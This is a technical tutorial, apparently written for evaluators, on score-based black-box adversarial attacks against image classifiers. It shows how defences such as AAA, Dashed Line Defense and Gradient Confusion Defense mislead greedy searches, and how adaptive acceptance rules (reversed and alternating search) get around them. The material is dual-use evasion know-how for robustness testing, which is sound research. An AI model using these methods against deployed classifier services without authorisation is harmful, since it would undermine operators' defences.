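# Designing adaptive attacks to test defences against query-based black-box attacks

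## Score-based query attacks and defences that alter the scores

An adversarial example is an input that differs only slightly from an ordinary one but makes a classifier assign the wrong label. For example, faint changes to a photograph of a cat can make a classifier label it a fox, though a person still sees a cat. Early attackers computed such changes from the model's parameters. An outsider usually can't, because many companies run their models behind a remote interface that takes an input and returns an answer. But if the answer includes a score for each possible class, the outsider can use a score-based query attack. The attacker sends an altered image, uses the change in scores to choose the next alteration, and repeats this until the label changes. *Adversarial Attack on Attackers* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2022) reports that such attacks can halve a classifier's accuracy within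 100 queries per image on CIFAR-10, a benchmark of small images.

One family of defences changes the scores before the attacker receives them, either directly or by adding noise at an earlier stage. The classifier itself stays the same, but the attacker has to work from misleading scores. The amount of protection depends on how the attacker uses those scores, so an evaluator who tries only one way of using them learns rather little about the defence.

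### Budgets, margins and success rates

An attacker works within a perturbation budget and a query budget. The perturbation budget, ε, is the largest input change allowed, measured in a stated norm. Under the ℓ∞ norm, no colour value may change by more than ε, so on a scale from 0 to 1, a budget of 0.05 lets every value shift by up to a twentieth of the range. The ℓ2 norm limits the square root of the sum of the squared changes, which lets an attacker change a few pixels a lot. The query budget is the number of times the attacker may query the model about one input. *Dashed Line Defense* (Fu, Guo and Luo, 2026) allows 2,500 queries per image. *BlackboxBench* (Zheng, Yan and colleagues, 2023), a large comparison of black-box attacks, allows 10,000 when any wrong label will do and 100,000 when the attacker wants a particular wrong label, because most attacks seeking a particular label would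 not have produced a single adversarial example with 10,000.

The attacker's guide is the margin loss. For an image x whose original class is y, with f_t(x) the score of class t,

$$\mathcal{L}(x) = f_y(x) - \max_{t \neq y} f_t(x).$$

Below zero, some other class has overtaken the original one and the label has changed. With invented scores for a cat photograph:

| Image | Cat | Fox | Dog | Margin loss | Label |
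|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 9.1 | 6.3 | 4.0 | 2.8 | cat |
| Partway through the attack | 8.0 | 7.2 | 4.4 | 0.8 | cat |
| Later | 7.4 | 7.9 | 4.1 | −0.5 | fox |

The class y has to stay fixed at "cat" throughout, but published definitions differ on this. *Mitigating Black-Box Score-Based Query Attacks via Gradient Confusion* (Javeri, Hezareh and colleagues, 2026) defines the loss as the largest probability minus the second largest, which is never negative. Zheng and colleagues clip the loss at zero and count zero as success. The units also differ. Chen and colleagues use logits, the raw scores before the model converts them to probabilities, and a margin of 6 is ordinary in logits, whereas a margin between probabilities cannot exceed 1. It helps to check the definition and the units before comparing logs from two codebases.

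Accuracy under attack is the share of test inputs that the model still classifies correctly after the attacker has used up the budget. Attack success rate is the share of initially correct inputs whose label the attacker changes. If the model initially classifies every test image correctly, the two add up to 100%. Fu and colleagues use such a set, with 1,000 ImageNet images, one per class. Their standard attack reduces an undefended WideResNet-50 to 1.6% accuracy, a success rate of 98.4%. The two measures may no longer add up to 100% when the defence itself changes labels. Random Noise Defense (RND), which adds noise to the input, reduces the same model's accuracy to 95.8% without any attack, at the higher of the two noise levels they tried. The defence therefore accounts for 4.2 points of any loss measured under attack.

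Papers also report how many queries an attack needed, usually averaged over its successes only. This can make a strong attack look slow, because its average includes hard images on which weaker attacks fail. In *Square Attack* (2020), Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues found that their ℓ2 attack averaged 1,100 queries on one network, against 651 for SimBA-DCT, but it failed on 7.1% of the images, while SimBA-DCT failed on 35.5%. On images where every attack they compared had succeeded, their attack averaged 352 queries and SimBA-DCT averaged 647.

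### Candidate generator and acceptance rule

Most of what follows depends on splitting an attack in two. The candidate generator proposes the next altered image, and the acceptance rule decides whether that image replaces the current one. The standard attack combines some generator with a greedy rule:

1. Take the clean image as the current image, and record its label and margin loss.
2. Have the generator propose a new image within the perturbation budget.
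3. Query the model on the proposal and compute its margin loss.
4. If that loss is lower than the current image's, make the proposal the current image. Otherwise throw it away.
5. Stop with a success if the loss is below zero, or with a failure if the query budget has run out. Otherwise go back to step 2.

Step 4 is the acceptance rule. Written out, with x_k the current image and x_new the proposal,

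$$x_{k+1} = \begin{cases} x_{\text{new}} & \text{if } \mathcal{L}(x_{\text{new}}) < \mathcal{L}(x_k), \\ x_k & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

Zheng and colleagues built their benchmark code around this split, with one block that generates perturbations and another that checks whether to accept them. *Consensus-based optimization for closed-box adversarial attacks and a connection to evolution strategies* (2025) keeps the proposals of an existing attack and replaces the search procedure around them. Attack designers had little reason to plan for traps in the loss surface or noisy readings when the target model was undefended. Fu and colleagues point out that designers have paid little attention to these problems and have concentrated on the generator, trying to produce good candidates efficiently.

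### Square Attack

Square Attack, whose proposals the consensus-based study borrowed, is the usual base for testing score-altering defences. Its ℓ∞ version first covers the image with vertical stripes one pixel wide, setting each colour channel of each stripe to +ε or −ε at random. At every iteration, it then picks a square at a random position and, in each colour channel, shifts the whole square up or down at random, clipping the result to stay within budget. Nearly every value in the image therefore stays perturbed by the full +ε or −ε. The attack keeps the new image only if its margin loss is lower than the best so far. It stores the current image's loss, so each iteration needs one query.

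The squares shrink on a fixed schedule. They start at 5% of the image's area, and over a budget of 10,000 iterations that percentage halves eight times, at iterations 10, 50, 200, 1,000, 2,000, 4,000, 6,000 and 8,000. On an image 224 pixels wide, the side of the square shrinks from 50 pixels to 3. Shorter budgets compress the schedule in proportion, so with 2,500 queries four of the eight halvings have happened by query 250. The squares shrink whether or not the attack is making progress, so if a defence stalls the search early, an attacker who escapes the stall late has only small squares left.

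Squares suit image classifiers because many classifiers process images through small square filters, and a square patch fits more whole filters than any other shape of the same area. Against an undefended ResNet-50, Andriushchenko and colleagues needed an average of 73 queries with squares and 339 with the same number of changed pixels scattered at random. Replacing the stripes with a uniformly random start raised the average from 73 to 91. All seven variants in that comparison used the same greedy rule.

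In BlackboxBench, Zheng and colleagues tested 16 score-based attacks and ranked Square Attack first among those that rely on random search. MCG ranked first overall, but it also uses surrogate models, which are substitute classifiers that the attacker holds and can inspect. Its success rate fell by only 10 to 15% across the benchmark's defences, in tests that demanded a particular wrong label and allowed 100,000 queries. Fu and colleagues use only Square Attack, on the ground that BlackboxBench (which they cite in its 2025 journal version) ranks it first among score-based attacks, although it does so only for random search.

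The case for Square Attack is therefore narrower. Chen and colleagues leave out surrogate-assisted attacks because these need access to training data that a real outsider would not have, and under that assumption Square Attack is a sensible choice. Fu and colleagues add that two common alternatives, Bandits and SignHunter, were too weak in their first trials to give meaningful results. Still, an evaluator who can obtain a plausible surrogate has no good reason to skip MCG. The benchmark also covers attacks only up to 2023. Dashtbani, Dousti Gandomani and Sadeghzadeh (2026), in *Random Logit Scaling*, rely less on any single attack by running six different ones.

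The main alternative to random search is gradient estimation. Here the attacker samples m random directions u_i, takes a small step of size μ along each, and averages the results into an estimate of the slope of the loss:

$$\hat{g}(x) = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} \frac{\mathcal{L}(x+\mu u_i)-\mathcal{L}(x)}{\mu}\,u_i .$$

They then move the image against that slope, project it back into the perturbation budget and repeat. Each move takes about m + 1 queries and uses the size of every difference in loss. Random search takes one query per proposal and uses only the sign of the difference. A defence can therefore spoil a gradient estimate by distorting the sizes of these differences, but it can disturb a random search only by making a better image look worse or a worse one look better.

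### How a small change in the scores misleads a greedy search

The true loss is the margin loss of the undefended model, and the observed loss is the margin loss that the attacker computes from the returned scores. Suppose the current cat image has a true loss of 2.8 and the generator proposes one with a true loss of 2.3. The greedy rule should accept the proposal because its true loss is lower. But if the defence returns scores that give observed losses of 2.6 for the current image and 2.9 for the proposal, the rule discards the proposal. Both observed losses are well above zero, so "cat" is the top label for both images, and an ordinary user would hardly notice the difference.

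If a proposal lowers the true loss by g, the defence reverses the comparison whenever it raises the proposal's loss, relative to the current image's, by more than g. A single square typically changes the loss only slightly, while the loss may be several units away from zero, where the label changes. The defence therefore has ample room to reorder neighbouring candidates without bringing the loss near zero.

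Not every distortion of the scores misleads a greedy search. If the observed loss always rose and fell with the true loss, as it would if the defence doubled every margin, each comparison would have the same result and the search would accept exactly the same images. The defence therefore has to change the order of the losses somewhere or answer at random. It can't reverse the order everywhere, because the scores would then be useless to honest customers. Chen and colleagues' defence, which they named AAA after their paper's title, reverses the trend locally, inside short intervals of the loss.

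Against the standard attack this works very well. Fu and colleagues ran Square Attack with its own greedy rule, ε = 0.05 and 2,500 queries, and one version of AAA raised the accuracy of WideResNet-50 from 1.6% to 73.4%. Yet AAA leaves the predicted labels alone, so every adversarial image that fools the bare model also fools the defended one. The 73.4% measures how often one particular search gets lost. Chen and colleagues are open about this and write that their method does not improve worst-case robustness; their aim is to stop attacks that are practical in deployment. (An attacker can also ignore the scores and search on labels alone, at a typical cost of thousands of queries where a score-based attack needs dozens.)

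### Where the demand for adaptive attacks came from

An adaptive attack is designed to defeat a particular defence. The demand for such attacks came from white-box research, where the attacker can read the model's parameters and compute gradients directly. Many defences of the 2010s seemed to resist gradient-based attacks because they made the gradients useless, without removing the adversarial examples. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) described this problem, and attacks tailored to individual defences soon broke many of them. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr et al., 2020) then set out general principles for designing such attacks. Fu and colleagues draw a parallel with their own subject, noting that defences whose designers ignored adaptive attacks turned out to have only appeared robust.

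Square Attack never computes a gradient, so its designers recommended it as a way to expose false robustness without building a new attack for each model. On a handwritten-digit classifier with useless gradients, one run of Square Attack reduced accuracy to 2.4% at an ℓ2 budget of 2.5, while a standard white-box attack restarted 100 times left it at 36.0%. Square Attack later became part of AutoAttack, a widely used test suite. But it relies on the order of the scores, which score-altering defences corrupt, so it can make these defences look more robust than they are.

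Adaptive attacks have been studied much less in the black-box setting, according to Fu and colleagues, and the white-box work often neglected the number of queries. In BlackboxBench, for example, Zheng and colleagues ran existing attacks against AAA, saw success rates drop sharply, and called it an ideal lightweight defence. Their tests support that conclusion only for attackers who don't change their acceptance rule. When Fu and colleagues tested AAA again, they kept the squares, the budgets and the loss, and changed only the rule for accepting a candidate. Any change in accuracy between those runs is therefore due to the rule, but the design doesn't test how another generator would have performed.

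## Working out how a defence misleads the search

An attacker who knows how a defence distorts the loss can choose an acceptance rule to suit it. An outsider has to guess the distortion, but an evaluator owns the model and can compute the true loss of every image the attack proposes. The evaluator's first task is therefore to write the defence as a map from true loss to observed loss.

Fu and colleagues distinguish two cases. A defence that rewrites the scores after the prediction has the form

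$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{obs}}(x) = D(\mathcal{L}_{\text{true}}(x)),$$

so the observed loss depends on a single number, and one curve describes the whole defence. A defence that alters the input first has the form

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{obs}}(x) = \mathcal{L}_{\text{true}}(D(x)),$$

and two images with the same true loss can then produce quite different observed losses.

### Logging both losses

During an attack run, the evaluator passes every proposal through both the defended and undefended models. The evaluator should log the query number, both losses, the top label and whether the attack kept the proposal. The attack must receive only the defended model's output, and the extra pass doesn't count towards the query budget. If the interface returns probabilities, the evaluator can still compute logit differences, because the difference between two classes' log-probabilities equals the difference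 between their logits.

This log can be used to plot both losses against the query number, and observed loss against true loss. Chen and colleagues published plots of the first kind for single images from CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. The line for AAA is nearly a mirror image of the line for the bare model, and on the CIFAR-10 image they discuss, both lines cross zero at the same point. But the attack in these plots followed the bare model's scores, so the plots show what AAA returns along a successful path, not where a search misled by AAA ends up. It is worth running the attack once on the bare model's scores and once on the defended model's. The first run covers the whole range of losses down to the change of label, so it shows how observed loss relates to true loss across that range, while the second shows where the search gets stuck.

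AAA has a public code repository (Chen, *AAA*), which gives the commands for Square Attack, for instance `python square.py --defense=AAALinear` for a WideResNet-28 on CIFAR-10. In the core routine, `margin_ori` is the true loss and `l_target` is the defence's target loss. The observed loss can differ from `l_target`, for a reason explained below, so the evaluator should compute the observed loss from the logits that the routine returns.

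From the same log, the evaluator can count how often the attack wrongly rejected a proposal whose true loss was lower than the current image's, and how often it wrongly accepted one whose true loss was higher. Sending the same image about ten times will show whether the defence randomises its responses.

### AAA-linear

Three published maps are deterministic and act on the loss alone: AAA-linear, AAA-sine and Dashed Line Defense (DLD). All three divide the true loss into intervals of length τ and distort it separately inside each one. With τ = 6 and the other published settings, their formulas give these observed losses:

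| True loss | AAA-linear | AAA-sine | DLD |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6.5 | 11.5 | 8.6 | 8.15 |
| 5.9 | 0.1 | 5.5 | 0.03 |
| 5 | 1 | 1.4 | 0.3 |
| 4 | 2 | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| 3 | 3 | 3 | 3.9 |
| 2 | 4 | 5.6 | 3.2 |
| 1 | 5 | 4.6 | 2.5 |

AAA-linear reflects the loss about the middle of its interval:

$$D(\mathcal{L}) = 2\lfloor \mathcal{L}/\tau \rfloor\,\tau + \tau - \mathcal{L}.$$

Suppose a greedy search is at a true loss of 6.5, which shows as 11.5. It rightly accepts a proposal at 5.9, which shows as 0.1, but then gets stuck. It rejects a much better proposal at 4, which shows as 2, and every other proposal with a true loss between 0 and 5.9. It can still move towards 6, where the observed loss approaches zero, but that raises the true loss. The only other proposal it would accept is one that changes the label, which would have to remove the entire remaining margin in a single step. The search would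 accept that proposal because AAA computes the margin for whichever class scores highest, so once "fox" scores higher than "cat", the attacker's loss for "cat" is negative.

A search that begins inside the lowest interval never makes progress. The cat photograph from the previous section has a true loss of 2.8, which AAA-linear returns as 3.2. The search discards a better proposal with a true loss of 2.3 because AAA-linear returns it as 3.7, and keeps a worse one at 3.4 because it is returned as 2.6. As the attack continues, it makes the model increasingly certain that the picture shows a cat.

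The distance between traps depends on τ. Chen and colleagues note that a larger τ makes it harder for an attacker to jump out of an interval. Square Attack is most likely to jump out early on, while its squares are large.

The map that an evaluator logs will not match the formula exactly, because AAA also tries to keep the confidence scores accurate for honest users. It searches for logits z that minimise

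$$\left|\mathcal{L}(z) - D(\mathcal{L})\right| + \beta\,\left|\text{conf}(z) - p\right|,$$

where conf(z) is the probability of the top class, p is a corrected confidence computed from the original logits, and β = 5. The search takes 100 optimisation steps. These two aims can conflict. If the top two logits differ by only 0.1, the top class can't have a probability above about 52%, whereas a true loss of 5.9 allows a confidence of up to 99.7%. The optimiser has to compromise, and Chen and colleagues report that the calibration term lowers the curve compared with the ideal one. On their plots the reversal survives. Still, an evaluator who simulates AAA from its formula alone is testing a slightly different defence.

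### AAA-sine

AAA-linear has a conspicuous feature. As the true loss falls past 6, the observed loss drops from about 12 to about 0, and an attacker who notices such drops may guess what the defence is doing. Chen and colleagues designed AAA-sine to smooth them out. Their formula looks complicated, but it simplifies if u stands for the position inside the interval, from 0 at the bottom to 1 at the top:

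$$D(\mathcal{L}) = \mathcal{L} + \alpha\tau\sin(2\pi u), \qquad u = \mathcal{L}/\tau - \lfloor \mathcal{L}/\tau \rfloor.$$

The amplitude α is 0.7, so with τ = 6 the observed loss differs from the true loss by at most 4.2. The sine is zero at both ends of each interval, so the observed loss is continuous from one interval to the next.

The slope of the map tells us where small steps mislead the attacker. Since u grows by 1/τ for each unit of loss,

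$$\frac{dD}{d\mathcal{L}} = 1 + 2\pi\alpha\cos(2\pi u).$$

The order of nearby losses is reversed where this slope is negative, which means where cos(2πu) < −1/(2πα). For α = 0.7 the right-hand side is −0.227, and the condition holds from u = 0.287 to u = 0.713. That is about 43% of the interval, or true losses from 1.72 to 4.28. (Chen and colleagues describe the reversed stretch more loosely as the middle half.) In general the reversed share is

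$$\frac{1}{\pi}\arccos\frac{1}{2\pi\alpha},$$

and it shrinks to nothing once α falls below 1/(2π), about 0.16. A defender who turned the amplitude down that far would no longer mislead a greedy search at all.

The 43% is not the share of searches that fail, because a modest stretch of reversed slope is enough to stop a greedy search. A search starting at a true loss of 5.5 first moves in the right direction, because the slope there is positive, until it reaches the bottom of the wave at 4.28, where the observed loss is 0.19. From there, proposals with a lower true loss look worse unless that loss is below about 0.04, where the observed loss has come back down to 0.19. To make further progress, the search would have to cover nearly the whole distance to the label change in one step.

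The settings matter when comparing papers. Javeri and colleagues tested AAA-sine with an interval of 4 and a deviation of 0.5. If their deviation is the α of the formula, the reversed share is still about 40%, but the wave's lowest point is at a true loss of 2.8, and a greedy search can escape with a leap of 2.6 instead of the 4.2 needed under the original settings. Their AAA-sine is therefore probably easier to beat than Chen and colleagues' original.

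### Dashed Line Defense

Each stretch of AAA-sine slopes one way, and an attacker who finds out which way can exploit that. Fu and colleagues designed DLD to avoid long stretches of either kind. Let b be the bottom of the interval and r the distance of the true loss above it. DLD then returns one of two values:

$$\text{upper branch: } b + h\tau + (1-h)\,r, \qquad \text{lower branch: } b + h\tau - h\,r.$$

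On a plot, the two branches start together at b + hτ and spread apart like a "<" sign until the upper one reaches the top of the interval and the lower one the bottom. A better image gets a lower observed loss on the upper branch, as it should, but a higher one on the lower branch.

A set S determines which branch applies. A loss inside S goes to the upper branch. In the experiments, S consists of slices of the interval, from 0 to 0.02 of its length, 0.04 to 0.06 and so on. With τ = 6, the branch therefore changes every 0.12 units of loss. Each branch looks like a dashed line on the plot, hence the name.

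With h = 0.3, the published setting, consider a greedy search that has just accepted an image with a true loss of 4. This image falls on the lower branch, so its displayed loss is 1.8 − 1.2 = 0.6. A better proposal, with a true loss of 3, would have a displayed loss of 0.9 on the lower branch or 3.9 on the upper one. The published S gives 3.9, but the greedy rule would reject the proposal either way. It also rejects every other better image in the interval, because the displayed loss on the lower branch rises as the true loss falls, and on the upper branch it never goes below 1.8. The rule does accept worse images on the lower branch, so this search too drifts back towards a true loss of 6.

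An attacker who preferred higher observed losses would be misled on the other branch. Starting from 4, this attacker would accept the image at 3, whose observed loss is 3.9. But an image at 2 has an observed loss of 3.2, so the attacker would reject it and start climbing the upper branch towards worse images.

To make progress, a greedy search has to keep landing on the upper branch. Fu and colleagues checked how often that happens by applying DLD to the predictions of MaxViT-T, an image classifier, on the ImageNet validation set. When S covered half of each interval, 49.93% of the outputs fell on the upper branch, and the other sizes of S that they tried matched just as closely. They then proved a bound for a variant that picks the upper branch at random with probability p. If no single proposal changes the true loss by ε or more, and the clean image has a loss of at least τ, a greedy search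 with unlimited queries succeeds with probability at most

$$p^{\lfloor(\tau-\epsilon)/\epsilon\rfloor}.$$

For p = 0.5, τ = 6 and ε = 0.5, the bound is 0.5 to the 11th power, about 0.05%. But in the paper's experiments on WideResNet-50, the standard Square Attack beat the deterministic version on 27.7% of the images. So the theorem's assumptions can't hold with values like these for many images. Some clean images may have a loss below 6, and some proposals, such as the opening stripes, surely change the loss by more than 0.5. The theorem explains why the trap works, but it doesn't predict well how often the trap works.

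AAA-linear is a special case of these formulas. With h = 1 and an empty S, every loss goes to the lower branch, which is exactly AAA-linear's reflection. Fu and colleagues accordingly observe that DLD becomes more like AAA-linear as S covers less of the interval or as its slices get wider. An evaluator who plots a DLD with unusual settings may find that it behaves like the older defence.

### Gradient Confusion Defense

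A map that acts only on the loss has a limitation. By the chain rule, the gradient of the observed loss is the gradient of the true loss multiplied by the slope of the map:

$$\nabla_x D(\mathcal{L}(x)) = D'(\mathcal{L})\,\nabla_x \mathcal{L}(x).$$

Such a defence can reverse the attacker's search direction or change the size of the signal, but it can't turn that direction sideways. Javeri and colleagues designed their Gradient Confusion Defense (GCD) to do this. It uses the model's Jacobian J, the table of derivatives of each logit with respect to each pixel, to choose returned probabilities that make the apparent direction of descent in pixel space wrong.

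The goal is to make the inner product of the true gradient and the exposed gradient as small as possible, ideally negative, while the returned probabilities stay close to the real ones. The exact problem is circular, because the exposed gradient depends on how the defence itself responds when the input moves. GCD gets round this with an approximation:

1. Compute the gradient of the true loss with respect to the logits, g, and the Jacobian J.
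2. Form the target −JᵀJg. Here Jg is the true gradient in pixel space, and Jᵀ carries it back to the space of logits.
3. Search for a probability vector whose own loss gradient, computed as if the original logits had produced it, points along the target. The sum of the absolute changes in probability may not exceed 0.5.
4. Rescale the vector so that it sums to 1. If another class has come out on top, swap the two values so that the original label stays first.

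For ImageNet, the third step adjusts only 20 of the 1,000 probabilities to save time, and the whole defence adds about 15% to the inference time. GCD causes more distortion than AAA, with absolute changes averaging 0.58 on 1,000 ImageNet images, compared with 0.28 for AAA. GCD's average exceeds the stated limit of 0.5, probably because the rescaling and the swap come after the constrained search.

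The angle θ between the true gradient and the exposed one determines how often a random search goes wrong. For a very small random step, each loss changes in proportion to the step's component along its own gradient. Only the part of the step that lies in the plane of the two gradients matters, and its direction in that plane is uniformly random. The two changes have opposite signs in two wedges of angle θ each, out of a full circle of 2π, so

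$$P(\text{wrong sign}) = \frac{2\theta}{2\pi} = \frac{\theta}{\pi}.$$

The attacker's comparison is always right at 0°, no better than chance at 90°, and always wrong at 180°. For steps of realistic size, Javeri and colleagues subtract a correction that grows with the step size and the number of input values. An ImageNet image has 150,528 input values, and Square Attack's steps are neither tiny nor Gaussian, so the formula is better treated as a rough guide than a guarantee.

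Javeri and colleagues measured the angles while Square Attack was running, on ten images from each dataset. The error rates in this table follow from θ/π:

| Measurement | Angle | Wrong comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| GCD, ImageNet, 200 queries | 24.5° to 84.4°, many near 50° | 14% to 47% |
| GCD, CIFAR-10, mean over 100 queries | about 25° to 28° | 14% to 16% |
| AAA-sine, CIFAR-10, mean after the first few queries | about 8° to 10° | 4% to 6% |

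All these angles are below 90°, so the inner product is still positive and a small step that looks good is more often good than bad. In this respect GCD falls short of its theory, which requires a negative inner product. The measurements suggest that GCD slows the search throughout, whereas DLD and AAA trap it.

An average angle is a poor measure of how AAA misleads a search, although Javeri and colleagues take AAA's small angles as evidence that it soon reveals the true direction again. A defence that maps the loss, as AAA does, should produce angles of either 0° or 180°, apart from the effects of the calibration term, and a mean of 9° would result if 5% of the readings were complete reversals. A single reversal in the right place can stall a greedy search for the rest of its query budget. In Javeri and colleagues' own tests on ViT-B/16, a transformer image classifier, Square Attack succeeded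 on 33.8% of images against GCD and 26.7% against AAA.

They also don't explain how they computed the exposed gradient, which affects what the angles mean. If they used the approximation from step 3, the angles show how well the optimiser met its target, but an attacker sees the actual change in the returned scores from one image to the next. An evaluator can measure this directly by trying many small random changes around an image on the attack path and recording the fraction for which the observed and true losses move in opposite directions. Multiplying that fraction by 180° gives an effective angle. This method needs no gradient and works for any defence.

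GCD should produce a cloud of points on the plot of observed against true loss, because images with the same true loss can have different Jacobians. But unlike defences that rely on chance, GCD always gives the same answer for the same image.

### Random defences

Random defences return different outputs for the same query, and they differ mainly in where they add the randomness. *On the Effectiveness of Small Input Noise* (2021) adds Gaussian noise to every incoming image, much as RND does. Of the baselines Javeri and colleagues tested, one adds noise to the model's hidden features and another to the output logits.

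Dashtbani and colleagues multiply all the logits by a random positive factor. This keeps the ranking of the classes, and therefore the label, but distorts the gaps between the scores. The protection comes from drawing a new factor for each query, since a fixed factor would not mislead a greedy search. Suppose the current image has a true loss of 2.8 and a factor of 2, while a better proposal has a true loss of 2.3 and a factor of 3. The attacker compares 5.6 with 6.9 and rejects the better image.

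Along an attack path, a random defence can produce the same sort of cloud of points as GCD, so the diagnosis should include repeated queries from the start. Repeating a query can show that a defence is random, but not whether the noise hides a deterministic distortion. If the defence is random, the evaluator should average many answers for each image and plot the averages against the true loss. A straight rising line means that only randomness misleads the search, while a wave or a sawtooth means that the defence combines randomness with a deterministic distortion.

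### From the distortion to a change of rule

The plots, the repeated queries and the count of acceptance errors usually show which type of distortion in the table below is present. The last column gives the acceptance rule to try first. That rule still needs testing, especially for GCD, whose errors don't indicate any single remedy.

| Distortion | What the log shows | Acceptance error | Change of rule to try first |
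|---|---|---|---|
| Order reversed throughout each interval (AAA-linear) | Falling lines with a jump between intervals | Rejects better images and keeps worse ones, except when a step crosses into a lower interval | Accept higher observed losses instead of lower ones |
| Order reversed in part of each interval (AAA-sine) | A continuous wave | Works until the bottom of the wave, then rejects every better image within reach | Switch direction whenever the search stalls |
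| Two interleaved branches (DLD) | Two dashed lines spreading apart in each interval | Rejects every better image in the interval after landing on the lower branch | Accept some worse candidates, at a fixed or a falling rate |
| Direction bent in input space (GCD) | A cloud of points, with identical answers to repeated queries | Misjudges a share of small steps that grows with the angle | Try switching direction and accepting worse candidates; averaging repeated answers can't help |
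| Random answers (input noise, feature noise, random scaling) | Different answers to repeated queries | Rejects better images and keeps worse ones by chance | Average several answers before comparing |

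## Reversing the direction of the search

AAA-linear reverses the order of the losses inside each interval, so better images have higher observed losses. An attacker can undo most of the defence's effect by reversing the acceptance rule to keep those images. Fu and colleagues report that reviewer feedback exposed this weakness and led to AAA-sine. Under AAA-sine, the observed loss rises with the true loss in some stretches and falls in others, so neither search direction works throughout. In 2026, two groups responded by publishing a search that changes direction whenever it stalls.

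### Four acceptance rules

The four rules below keep the standard attack's candidate generator, margin loss and budgets. They change only the test for accepting a proposal. The simplest rule always goes in the opposite direction:

$$x_{k+1} = \begin{cases} x_{\text{new}} & \text{if } \mathcal{L}_{\text{obs}}(x_{\text{new}}) \geq \mathcal{L}_{\text{obs}}(x_k), \\ x_k & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

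Any attack that climbs like this must check every answer for a changed label before it applies the formula. An image that changes the label has a negative observed loss, so the formula would otherwise discard it.

Chen and colleagues tested the opposite rule and also a bidirectional one, but their paper describes both in a sentence and gives no pseudocode. A simple bidirectional attack would work like this:

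1. Start two searches from the same clean image, each with half the query budget.
2. In one search, keep the proposals that lower the observed loss. In the other, keep the proposals that raise it.
3. Count a success if either search changes the label.

Their own version may do more, because they write that both attacks use the unusual jumps in AAA-linear's loss to choose a direction. Chen's published code is the best starting point for reproducing their numbers. It runs the bidirectional attack with `--loss=bi`, and `--loss=up` appears to run the opposite attack.

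Fu and colleagues' reverse tactic alternates between the two directions within a single search:

1. Set the direction to "down" and the count of consecutive rejections to zero.
2. Generate a proposal and query the model. If the label has changed, stop with a success.
3. If the direction is "down", accept the proposal if its observed loss is lower than the current image's. If the direction is "up", accept it if its observed loss is at least as high.
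4. After an acceptance, reset the count to zero. After a rejection, add one.
5. If the count has reached t, switch direction and reset the count.
6. Go back to step 2 until the query budget runs out.

Here t is the stagnation threshold, which Fu and colleagues set to 23. The attack stores only the current image, its observed loss, the direction and the count, so each proposal still needs one query.

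The fourth rule is the Pendulum attack of Dashtbani and colleagues. The attacker searches downwards until k attempts in a row have failed, then upwards until another k have failed, and so on. This is the same rule as the reverse tactic, except that the threshold has a different letter. Neither paper cites the other. Dashtbani and colleagues present the attack as a response to the way AAA-sine misleads both random search and gradient estimation, but they tested it only inside Square Attack, with k = 5 and k = 10.

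### Alternating through AAA-linear

Suppose that the true loss is 8, in the second interval of AAA-linear with τ = 6, so that the observed loss is 10. If no single proposal changes the loss by much, the alternating search goes through these phases:

| Direction | True loss | Observed loss | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Down | 8 to 11.8 | 10 to 6.2 | Drifts the wrong way, then stalls |
| Up | 11.8 to 6.1 | 6.2 to 11.9 | Makes real progress, then stalls at the border |
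| Down | 6.1 to 5.8 | 11.9 to 0.2 | Crosses the border, then stalls |
| Up | 5.8 to 0.1 | 0.2 to 5.9 | Makes real progress until the label changes |

The attacker has to alternate between climbing and descending because of the border at 6. The observed loss is close to 12 just above the border and close to 0 just below it, a drop of two interval lengths. A climbing search rejects every image below the border, so only a descending search will cross it. The always-opposite rule therefore gets stuck at 6.1. It works on images that are already in the lowest interval after Square Attack has added its opening stripes, because a single climb from there leads to the label change. Running two separate searches doesn't work either, because the descending search can cross the border but then stalls, while the climbing search, which could continue from there, is stuck above the border with a different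 image.

Crossing a border is also risky, because the search can lose progress on either side of it. At 6.1 the observed loss is 11.9, so a descending search will accept a worse image at 6.4, where the observed loss is 11.6. It then needs a step of more than 0.4 to cross. If it keeps drifting, it ends up near 12 again and has to repeat the climb. After crossing to 5.8, the search stalls and starts to climb from an observed loss of 0.2. It would then accept a proposal at 6.1, whose observed loss of 11.9 is much higher, and undo the crossing. The risk fades once the search is too far below the border for a single proposal to take it back.

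The stalls also use queries. The path in the table includes three stalls, which at t = 23 means at least 69 rejected proposals. That is a small part of a budget of 2,500 queries but most of a budget of 100. Each further interval adds two more stalls, or 46 rejections.

### Wrong turns on AAA-sine

AAA-sine has no borders to jump across, but it has peaks and troughs. With the original settings, a greedy search stalls in the trough at a true loss of 4.28, where the observed loss is 0.19. When the search starts to climb, it can leave the trough on either side:

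| Turning point | New direction | Right turn leads to | Wrong turn leads to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trough at 4.28 | Up | Peak at 1.72 | Peak at 7.72 |
| Peak at 1.72 | Down | The label change | Trough at 4.28 |

(All the positions are true losses.) The observed loss rises on both sides of a trough and falls on both sides of a peak, so the acceptance rule doesn't distinguish the right direction from the wrong one. The first few accepted proposals determine which way the search goes. If the generator produced more and less adversarial images equally often, the search would be equally likely to go the right way or the wrong way after each switch, and it would move back and forth between turning points until it happened to reach the label change. Late in an attack, the odds are probably worse, because most random changes to an image that the attack has already improved will make it less adversarial.

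An attacker could guard against wrong turns by storing the image at each turning point. The peaks of AAA-sine rise by 6 units from one interval to the next, so a right turn from the trough leads to a peak with an observed loss of 5.81, and a wrong turn leads to one at 11.81. Once the observed loss is clearly above 5.81, an attacker who has worked out these heights knows that the turn was wrong and can return to the stored image. The published rules don't include this safeguard, so their results may understate how much an attacker can gain by changing direction.

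### What AAA's designers tested

Chen and colleagues ran their two adaptive attacks on a WideResNet-28 with all 10,000 test images of CIFAR-10, an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 and 100 queries per image. These are the accuracies under attack:

| Attack | AAA-linear | AAA-sine |
|---|---|---|
| Standard Square Attack | 81.36% | 78.34% |
| Bidirectional | 62.91% | 76.69% |
| Always opposite | 57.31% | 76.41% |

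The opposite attack lowered AAA-linear's accuracy by 24 points and AAA-sine's by less than two. Accuracy varied by only about a quarter of a point across five repeated runs of the standard attack on AAA-linear, so the small losses on AAA-sine are probably real. AAA-sine is about three points weaker than AAA-linear against the standard attack, which Chen and colleagues accepted in exchange for resistance to adaptive attackers. They concluded that neither direction of search was likely to defeat AAA-sine.

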